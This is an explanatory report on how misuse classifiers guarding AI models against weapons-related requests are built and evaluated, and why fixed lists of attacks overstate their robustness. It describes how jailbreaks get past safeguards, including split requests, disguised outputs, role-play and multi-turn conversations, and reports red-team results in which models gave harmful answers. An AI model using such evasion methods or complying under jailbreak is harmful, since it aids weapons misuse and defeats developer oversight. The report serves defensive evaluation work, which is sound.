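# Evaluating misuse classifiers against adaptive jailbreak attacks

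## What misuse classifiers do and how they are attacked

A misuse classifier is an automated filter that reads a user's input to an AI model, the model's output, or both, and blocks exchanges it scores as dangerous. AI developers use these filters mainly to keep their models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some users will try to bypass the filter, so evaluators need to find out before release how well it withstands people who study it and change their approach.

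Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, usually by rewarding refusals that human or AI raters approve of. This training alone has not been enough to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get an AI system to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that many highly effective jailbreaks were easy to find with a web search and got around the refusals of most models that had no classifier protecting them. Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes it as far harder to jailbreak than its predecessor even with the classifiers switched off, but OpenAI still runs classifiers as well. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard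 for the most advanced models.

A separate filter is also quicker to change than the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic started from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, used a language model to generate training examples from the list, and trained the classifier on those examples. When the threat changes, the developer edits the list and retrains the classifier.

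### One request from start to finish

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has restricted the topic of sourdough baking, and a user asks what temperature suits a starter. Before the main model writes anything, an input classifier reads the whole prompt and scores it. If the score is above a set limit, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the main model begins to answer in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. An output classifier rescores the answer so far at every token, and if the score crosses the limit, the system stops the answer, even mid-sentence.

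Systems differ in what they do after blocking a request. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer logs each incident, suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests and eventually bans them. A blocked request may still get an answer. When a biology request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The attacker then receives the weaker model's answer, so an evaluator has to grade that too.

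The software around a classifier can fail even when the classifier works. Sharma and colleagues organised red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system so that its developer can measure and fix its weaknesses. One participant's report looked like a complete break, but the cause was a deployment bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Running the classifier alone on saved transcripts would not have revealed this bug.

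### The main designs

Sharma and colleagues paired an input classifier with a streaming output classifier, both language models retrained for the task. The output classifier's task is harder because at each token it must estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given only the part written so far. The system can't undo a decision to stop, so the highest score reached at any point determines whether the answer is blocked, and training gradually shifts towards that running maximum.

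Each classifier in this pair sees only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two broad kinds of attack that succeeded by exploiting this. One kind scatters a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the output makes no sense without the input.

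Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input that prompted it. They used the existing input classifier, without training a new model, and had it keep reading as the answer was generated. (The "output classifier" in Clymer and colleagues also reads both sides, so this report would call it an exchange classifier.) Red teamers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half as many per query. Two is a small number for a comparison, and the two systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

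Cost is the main reason for the next design, the probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the system normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability of harm. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one token with an unusual score doesn't block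 a harmless answer.

On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic adds, in a plain-language account of the work, that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. That may be right, but saved exchanges can't establish it, because the attacks in them don't change in response to the probe. Anthropic's alignment researchers ended their earlier work on low-compute detectors with the same reservation and called for further testing against adaptive attacks.

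In a two-stage cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only what it flags to a second classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but goes unnoticed by the user, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and a weighted mix of the two scores decides the outcome. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious attack. This is better evidence for the probe than the saved exchanges were, although it concerns the whole system rather than the probe alone. The first stage of OpenAI's cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, checks whether the topic is biology,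 while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

In the cascade, anything the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so an evaluator who measures the second stage's accuracy on its own can badly overestimate how well the whole system performs.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

All these designs produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. The classifier can block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

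In the sourdough ban example, an allowed question about wheat allergy might score 0.40 and a disguised question about starters 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.3 blocks both. Because the allowed question scores higher, no threshold can block the starter question while allowing the allergy question, and only a better classifier would help.

Developers usually decide first how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted competing classifiers until each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and compared how many attacks got through. Without a limit on false positives, a robustness figure is hard to interpret.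 For example, the prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave their red teamers was very hard to break but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Developers sometimes accept many false positives on purpose so that fewer harmful requests get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns the model's cybersecurity safeguards, uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks for this reason. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it narrowed that block by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, rather than just moving the threshold.

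### Jailbreaks, attackers and success rates

Some jailbreaks matter very little because of the safety margin. In Anthropic's scheme for Fable 5, a minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all of the harmful questions in a domain, and CBRN evaluations mostly look for this kind.

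The reason is how developers expect weapons misuse to happen. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI reasons similarly in the Astra system card and is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of defence. Sharma and colleagues add that non-experts can't check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to them. Anthropic concedes that it has no confident view on whether someone could get enough from one session to make a detailed plan, and that its safeguards would offer less assurance if they could.

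Published definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. Sharma and colleagues require a strategy that reliably draws out highly detailed answers on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". Under Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, the strategy need only work on the majority of questions. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard for quality. They define a universal jailbreak as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is the same as unrestricted access would give. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack universal when it gets answers to all eight of their test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. An attack that only just met that threshold would fail Clymer and colleagues' test. Anthropic's more recent documents treat universality as a matter of degree, and its draft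 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives it a graded score. What "no known universal jailbreak" means therefore depends on which definition the developer used.

Most of these definitions require knowing what the unprotected model would have said. Evaluators learn this from a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that answers everything. The comparison matters because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Under two different jailbreaks, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attack can therefore get past the classifier and still produce a poor answer, so graders score the answer against the helpful-only model's.

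The most common summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain an answer graded as harmful. It depends heavily on which attempts are counted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing where the prompts came from. Sharma and colleagues measured it for refusal-trained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got about 14% on one collection of prompts and 86% on another. Red teamers had written the prompts behind the low figure. Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to these only 16% of the time, apparently because many had been so heavily reworded. For the other collection, the team had removed every prompt that failed against a helpful-only model. The topics and grading rules also differed. Adding classifiers reduced the rates to 0.5% and under 5%, respectively.

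Attack prompts can come from a static set or from an adaptive attacker. A static set is a fixed collection written without reference to the classifier under test, while an adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, with the production classifiers off. The static set contained prompts that attacker models had produced while trying to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The adaptive attackers could read Astra's replies and adjust over several turns. When they were allowed n attempts, OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if all n failed.

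After release the attackers are adaptive, and the evaluator doesn't know who they are. The evaluator has to predict before release what they will manage, using only the people and programs it could recruit. Clymer and colleagues warn that safeguards can become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows, and Sharma and colleagues say that their red teamers were only a subset of possible attackers. Cunningham and colleagues' tests of an earlier cascade show how much the choice of attackers can matter. Participants in their paid bounty programme sent the system 569,000 queries, but no single jailbreak got it to answer every test question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

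## Stating what the classifier must withstand

Developers' policies usually state what users may not do. A test can't refute such a rule, because the rule doesn't specify whether the safeguards will stop someone who breaks it. The evaluator's first task is to turn the policy into a claim about the safeguards that is precise enough that a test could disprove it.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

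In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must achieve. Its example turns a usage rule, that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to do so, which shifts the obligation from the user to the developer. The Institute also advises naming the threat actors (the people who might misuse the model) and any assumptions. Without those additions, the example requirement is too strict to be useful, because a single success by anyone, after any amount of effort, would mean the safeguards had failed.

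The second step is to write a safeguards plan, which lists three kinds of measure. System safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep threat actors off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The third step is to gather evidence from sources such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders either collect this evidence or check it. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient and writes a justification, which the Institute would like outside reviewers to see.

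A developer has to set the requirement before testing because it determines what counts as evidence. A developer that writes it after seeing the results can choose one that the results already meet. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this by requiring the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

### From a policy to a claim

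That policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. The protections had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this phrase has several reasonable readings. The strictest would require the company to guard against every path to harm, or to stop the identified threats every time. Anthropic rejected these readings as disproportionately burdensome, and pointed out that the policy provided for fixing breaches. It chose to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals get CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in them.

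That is still hard to refute, because nobody has said how large an obstacle must be to count as significant. Anthropic argued that it had no solid real-world statistics on which to base a numerical target. However, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper defends the numerical claim that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the AI assistant stays below a threshold T. A red team can't observe expected harm, so the developer needs a quantitative risk model to connect the test results to T.

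Anthropic made one falsifiable prediction, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than about 10–20% of days. Checking this would require a firm definition of "highly effective", and Anthropic concedes that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak that makes the model's answers somewhat worse still qualifies.

### What a complete requirement names

A red team can directly test a claim about what a given attacker can get from the system with a given amount of effort. The claim has to name the domain, the attacker's skill, resources, and access, and the level of help that counts as failure. The table uses the earlier example of the sourdough ban to compare a weak requirement with a testable one. The numbers are invented.

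| | Weak requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Safeguards must prevent users from getting help with sourdough. | No one person without baking training, working for up to 40 hours from an ordinary account, can get five or more of eight target questions answered at half the helpful-only model's level of detail. |
| Domain | Sourdough, with no limits given | Making and keeping a starter, as covered by the eight questions |
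| Attacker | Any user | One person, no baking training, skilled at jailbreaking, 40 hours |
| Access | Not stated | An ordinary account on the public product, with no exemptions |
| Failure | Any help | Five sufficiently detailed answers, by any method or mix of methods |

If one tester gets five such answers within 40 hours, the classifier fails the testable requirement. If nobody does, that is weaker evidence that the classifier meets it, and the strength of that evidence depends on who tried. The weak requirement has no clear failure condition, because a reader could take "help" to mean a full recipe or just the word "flour".

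The table lists the attacker's two skills separately because they are independent. Someone can know nothing about baking and still be very good at jailbreaking. An evaluator who takes "novice" to mean unskilled at both will recruit testers who give up early, and the classifier will look stronger than it is.

What a classifier must withstand depends on the attacker as well as the domain. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends two industry-wide standards for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, the developer should make a strong case that jailbreaks are difficult to use reliably and sustainably. For a model that could help, say, an expert-backed team with moderate resources make novel weapons, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Anthropic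 promises less in its own plan for novel weapons. It would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and says it can't commit unilaterally to the industry standard. If a skilled team jailbroke a model, that could therefore disprove a claim to meet the industry standard without showing that Anthropic had broken its own plan.

The policy also changes quickly, so an evaluator should record which version a requirement comes from. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, three months after version 3.0, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

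Some standards assume a much weaker attacker. FAR.AI, an organisation that tests AI models' safeguards, sets a minimal standard in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). To meet it, a model needs the defences already in wide use against readily accessible attacks. FAR.AI warns that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure, because the standard leaves out some jailbreak methods and some domains of harm.

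The access entry determines which safeguards the attacker encounters. Anthropic's safeguards report considers several ways an attacker might get persistent help with a weapon. The attacker might use a published universal jailbreak, find one alone or buy one. They might also exploit a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or use a stolen copy that someone else has made available. The last category covers any other route, such as asking harmless-looking questions. Attacking the classifier from an ordinary account gives evidence about jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions, but not about exemptions, which depend on how well the company vets its customers, or about theft, which depends on its security.

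Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the protections target long, end-to-end weapons workflows. They aren't meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are commonly available, so a tester who extracts one such fact has not refuted Anthropic's claim. Before release, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of a virology test. An item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the answer. Both sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic never expected to block everything in them, and these rates alone don't show that the classifiers failed. On questions from Anthropic's own trial of planning an attack, the classifiers blocked 100%.

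### The argument for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because of what a novice would need from a model. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model can significantly help a novice only if its answers meet three conditions. The answers must be reliable, because novices can't check them. They must also cover the vast majority of the questions on which the novice needs guidance, and be detailed enough to get someone through a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak, as Sharma and colleagues define it, meets all three conditions.

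The argument also depends on Anthropic's assumption that a weapons project needs many answers over weeks or months. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that this assumption comes from biosecurity specialists, who described processes that require knowledge and skill, often fail and frequently contain bottleneck steps. Anthropic withholds the details to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders can't check the assumption.

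Even if the premise is right, it shows only that a novice needs many good answers. A determined group could look for a separate jailbreak for each question, and critics of Anthropic's scaling policy have argued that this makes the focus on universal jailbreaks a mistake. One of them guessed that about ten hours of effort is enough to jailbreak any model. If each question took that long, 30 questions would take 300 hours. Four people working full time could finish in about two weeks, a small part of a project lasting months.

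Anthropic's own results give this objection some support. In a public challenge, it asked people to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier classifier. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, so getting one answer was far easier than getting the full set. The four took an average of 50 hours, or about six hours per question.

Defenders of the classifiers reply that finding each new jailbreak takes many failed queries, which give the developer's monitoring more chances to notice the attacker. They also doubt that the group would know when it had succeeded. A jailbroken model may give a plausible but wrong procedure, or several that contradict each other, and people without expertise couldn't choose between them. Unlike a real attacker, participants in the public challenge had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good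 enough. Even so, the sixth question took each of them at least 40 rounds of feedback, and those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

This reply works better against novices than against the determined group in the objection. A group that includes an expert can check the answers. One of the classifiers' defenders also conceded that the focus on universal jailbreaks is hard to justify against attackers who do their own jailbreaking. The point about monitoring relies on safeguards outside the classifier, so an evaluator who accepts it has to test those too. Anthropic's catch-all route would cover a string of separate jailbreaks, but Anthropic's reason for thinking that route unlikely applies only to harmless-looking questions.

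The choice of test should depend on the attacker. If the worry is novices who copy published methods, it makes sense to test for universal jailbreaks, because one published jailbreak could serve all of them. For a group that can devise its own jailbreaks, the requirement should limit how many target questions the group can get answered in a given time, whatever mix of methods it uses. The evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose measures this by plotting, for each red teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

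### Results that fall outside the claim

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, FAR.AI jailbroke it in a six-hour test. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, reported this as a "universal jailbreak" that Anthropic had missed, but then quoted a footnote that weakened this criticism. FAR.AI's test concerned a chemical weapon, and although Anthropic's announcement referred to CBRN weapons in general, the footnote limited the new classifiers to biological weapons for the time being.

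The test revealed that the model would help with chemical weapons, but the classifiers did not cover that topic, so the result did not show how well they withstood attacks on the topic they did cover. FAR.AI's testers acknowledged that they had overlooked the footnote. They later found a general method that also worked in biology, after about 40 person-hours, and reported it so that Anthropic could fix the vulnerability.

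The same mismatch can make a classifier look better than it is. The public challenge that Anthropic cited in support of its safeguards used classifiers trained on chemical weapons, while those it was about to deploy covered biology. Robustness differs between domains, so a red team's difficulty with chemical questions can't establish that a classifier is robust on biology. Anthropic warned that its deployed classifiers were also smaller and had to produce fewer false positives, so they might be less robust than the challenge implied.

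A narrow scope can be a reasonable choice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of Anthropic's advisers on the policy, leaves open whether high robustness on a few topics is better than moderate robustness on many. Either way, readers need to know which topics a result covers. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, reports how many of five misuse domains each universal jailbreak works in.

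### The classifier or the whole system

A requirement also has to specify whether it applies to the classifier or the whole deployed system. Anthropic's system includes slower monitors that examine exchanges afterwards, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and a process for retraining the classifier quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing everything together is often impractical, and suggests testing the parts separately and combining the results into an estimate of how much they slow an attacker down. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer assesses account bans separately and then adjusts the red team's curves to reflect them.

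A classifier can fail its own test without making the claim about the system false. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and the developer notices it, the developer may be able to adjust the classifier soon enough to interrupt a project that needs months of help. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

Protections can fail even with a perfect classifier, as with the deployment bug that let extra tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic regards any period when its output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful questions as somewhat worse than one when a universal jailbreak is available. Its 2025 policy also required it to show that the protections held when a partner company hosted the model, since the partner might have different safeguards.

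Testing the classifier alone is quicker and shows more clearly what needs fixing, so it makes sense to write one requirement for the classifier and another for the whole system. To test the classifier, the evaluator can switch off account bans so that red teamers can keep trying and the results reflect the classifier alone. To test the system, red teamers should attack the public product with every safeguard running. Both requirements should name the model, the classifier version and the blocking threshold, because changing any of them can change the result.

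## Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

The easiest way to check a requirement like the one for the sourdough ban is to collect jailbreaks that have worked before, run them against the classifier and count how many get through. This measures how well the classifier handles attacks that resemble old ones, but the requirement concerns people who will try something else when an attack fails.

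In most machine learning, a test on saved examples predicts future performance fairly well. If a classifier labels 99% of a random sample of photographs correctly, it will probably do about as well on the next batch from the same source. Such tests are less reliable for misuse classifiers because attackers choose their inputs. Someone who finds that 99 prompts fail and one works will keep using the one that works, so the classifier's failure rate against that person rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

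Saved attacks also tend to be easier to block than new ones, because developers have had time to train on them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the public collections are small, so a defence can overfit, learning those examples and little else. Suppose a developer retrains its sourdough classifier until it blocks all 200 prompts on a list. If most of those prompts use the same two kinds of disguise, the perfect score shows that the classifier has learned those two but gives almost no evidence that it would block a third.

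### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but a classifier mislabels them. Many teams proposed defences and reported high robustness against known attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading conference. Standard attacks followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences disrupted the gradient without making the classifier much harder to fool. The paper's attacks allowed for this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits each team had set on the attacker.

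One of these defences re-encoded the colours of each pixel. Its designers built an attack for it, and the defended classifier still labelled 80% of the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced it to 30% with a stronger attack. A classifier trained the same way without the new encoding still labelled about 50% correctly, so the encoding had reduced robustness while appearing to improve it.

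"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do). If the developer changes the defence after the test, the testers have to attack the new version. Attacks written for last month's version of a misuse classifier therefore become a fixed list as soon as the developer retrains it.

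*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their designers had tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, even though almost all had been tested this way. Designers had often taken an attack that was adaptive against someone else's defence and run it unchanged on their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so each defence needed an attack tuned to it.

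Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate what share of all defences would fail. It does show that a paper can pass review at a leading conference even when the test it describes as adaptive was too weak. An evaluator who reads that a test was adaptive should ask what the attackers changed after learning how the defence worked.

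The success rates from this research don't apply to misuse classifiers, because the image attackers usually had full access to the model's weights, while a chatbot user sees only the replies. Evaluators can still use the same procedure, in which they fix the version of the classifier, tell the testers what a real attacker could know or find out, and then let them design their attacks.

Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. A developer who wants to slow down a weapons project does have a reason to measure effort, as the sourdough requirement does with its 40-hour limit. But that limit should be based on how much time a real attacker could spend. If an evaluator has time for only four hours of testing, the result doesn't show that the classifier would withstand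 40 hours of attack.

### Scoring each question by the best attack on it

When testers have several attacks, they also need a way to combine the results. Let f(a(x)) equal 1 if the defence holds when someone uses attack a on item x, and 0 if it fails. One option is to calculate the defence's average score against each attack and report the lowest:

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]

Athalye and colleagues recommend finding the most damaging attack for each item first, and averaging afterwards:

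mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

The recommended robustness figure is the share of harmful goals for which the classifier blocks every variant of the attack. It can never be higher than the share for which the classifier blocks a given variant, and it can be much lower. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a comparison of defences for language models, describes the corresponding attack success rate, which counts a harmful goal as achieved if any variant succeeds.

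As an invented example, suppose an evaluator has ten questions about sourdough and three saved attacks.

| | Questions 1–3 | Questions 4–6 | Questions 7–8 | Questions 9–10 | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Yes | No | No | No | 3 of 10 |
| Attack B | No | Yes | No | No | 3 of 10 |
| Attack C | No | No | Yes | No | 2 of 10 |
| Any of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 8 of 10 |

Eight of the 30 attempts succeed, so the mean success rate is 27%. The best single attack reaches 30%, and all three combined reach 80%. The defence therefore scores 70% by the first formula and 20% by the second.

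The mean is the probability that an attempt picked at random from this test would succeed. It depends on the list of attacks as much as on the classifier. If the evaluator adds a fourth attack that never works, the mean falls to 20%, even though the classifier is as easy to break as before. The other two figures stay the same.

The 30% figure measures how far someone could get by copying one method from the list, which is the relevant measure if the concern is a novice using a published jailbreak. The 80% figure measures how many questions someone could get answered by trying every method on the list. The developer could truthfully report that the test found no universal jailbreak, yet the classifier would fail a requirement that no mix of methods get more than half of the questions answered.

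Even 80% may understate the success rate of an attacker who adapts. If attack A failed on question 9, such an attacker would change it and try again, and the table doesn't show whether that would work. The figure could also be too high for a novice who can't tell which of three answers is good.

The number of attempts also affects the measured attack success rate. Luo and Han sent undisguised harmful requests to six models with no added defences. With five attempts at each goal, the models gave a harmful answer at least once for 23% of the goals on average, and with 80 attempts this rose to 37%. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts.

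### The same gap in defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that the attack success rate against one open-source pipeline of input and output classifiers rose from 0% with earlier attacks to 71% with a new one.

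The pipeline is the closer match to a CBRN safeguard, because it has the same basic design and the test questions concerned catastrophic misuse. Many of the twelve defences in the other study guard against prompt injection, in which a third party plants text to hijack a model that is working for someone else. None of the twelve was a CBRN classifier from a leading developer, and the classifiers that Anthropic's red teamers attacked for thousands of hours held up far better. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power to learn whether each defence could be broken at all. Their attack success rates don't show how long a novice with an ordinary account would need to break one.

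Both studies establish that a defence can score almost perfectly on a fixed list of attacks and still fail most of the time against an attacker who adapts. A robust classifier would also score almost perfectly, so the score can't be used to distinguish a robust defence from a weak one. An adaptive test is better for this purpose, but it can't prove robustness either. At most, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

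### Ten models and three fixed forms of attack

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) from the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI applied a fixed test to ten commercial models. They used 200 CBRN requests of their own and 180 from FORTRESS, an existing benchmark. Each model received every request once as a plain question, once in disguised wording, and once inside a role-play scenario. Two raters judged whether each answer was safe.

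On the team's own requests, the median success rate across the ten models was 33.8% for plain questions, 51.5% for disguised wording and 86.0% for role-play. All the models received the same requests, which allows comparisons between the forms. GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 27% of plain questions and 84% of role-play ones, so an evaluator who sent only plain questions would have badly underestimated the problem. The models differed by far more than chance could explain. Claude Opus 4's rates ranged from 2% to 28% depending on the form, and Mistral Small's from 89% to 96%.

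The high rates are strong evidence that those models were poorly protected, since anyone could have used the same forms of attack. The low rates for Claude Opus 4 are much weaker evidence that it was well protected, because they show only that it resisted three forms of attack that nobody had adapted to it. FAR.AI's testers needed only six hours to jailbreak the same model on chemical weapons. The fixed test also can't distinguish the model's own refusals from blocks by its classifiers.

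Kumar and colleagues pool the models and forms into an overall success rate of 57.1%, much as the 27% figure in the sourdough example pools the attacks. They don't report how many requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the three forms. For GPT-4.1, that share is at least 84%, and it could be higher if plain or disguised wording worked where role-play failed.

An attack's strength also depended on the requests the team paired it with. Disguised wording raised the median success rate by about 18 percentage points on the team's own requests. On the FORTRESS requests, which their writers had already made adversarial, it added only three points, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who used only FORTRESS might have judged disguised wording ineffective and dropped it from the test.

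Finally, unsafe answers were not always useful. The raters counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful content from the prompt, and they didn't compare its level of detail with that of a helpful-only model's answer. A rate of 86% therefore doesn't mean that a novice would have got substantial help with 86% of the requests.

### Cisco's fixed prompts and longer conversations

In a fixed test like this one, the attacker never reads the reply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares that kind of test with one in which the attacker does. The Cisco researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 commercial models. They also ran 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could change approach between messages.

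Some models that looked very safe on the single prompts did much worse in conversation. Attackers' success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equal on the single prompts, but attackers succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 in conversation, a difference that a buyer relying on the fixed test would have missed.

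Three Amazon models showed the opposite pattern. For Nova Lite, the attack success rate fell from about 64% on single prompts to 29% in conversation. Conley and Chang suggest that some models may be unusually resistant to repeated attempts, but the attacks may have been too weak. Someone who can hold a conversation can also send the single prompts, so on the same questions the best conversational attacker can't do worse. Athalye and colleagues treat a similar result in image research as a warning sign. If attackers with less access do better than attackers with more, the stronger attackers are probably not using their access well. Differences in subject matter between Cisco's two sets may also explain part of the fall.

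The conversational attackers were only partly adaptive. They responded to what the model wrote, but the analysis covers the same five families of strategy for every model, and the testers did not design a new attack for each model. Real attackers could, so the higher figures aren't upper limits.

For CBRN classifiers, the study is useful mainly for what it shows about evaluation method. Its results concern general harms such as hate speech, and Conley and Chang describe it as a test of base models, not of products with content filters. It therefore does not report a success rate against any CBRN classifier.

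News coverage later blurred this point. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline also gave attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure comes from the general test in May and is for one configuration of xAI's Grok, not any of those three chatbots.

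The July finding is still evidence that a persistent user could get all three chatbots to comply. To judge a classifier from it, an evaluator would need to know how many conversations failed, how the answers compared with a helpful-only model's, and whether the same approach worked on other target questions.

### What fixed lists are good for

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and repeat, and it can show conclusively that a classifier has failed. If a well-known jailbreak still works, the classifier isn't robust against people who can look that jailbreak up, and there is little point in paying experts to find a new one until the developer has fixed it. FAR.AI uses known attacks this way in its minimal standard, which is protection against readily accessible attacks.

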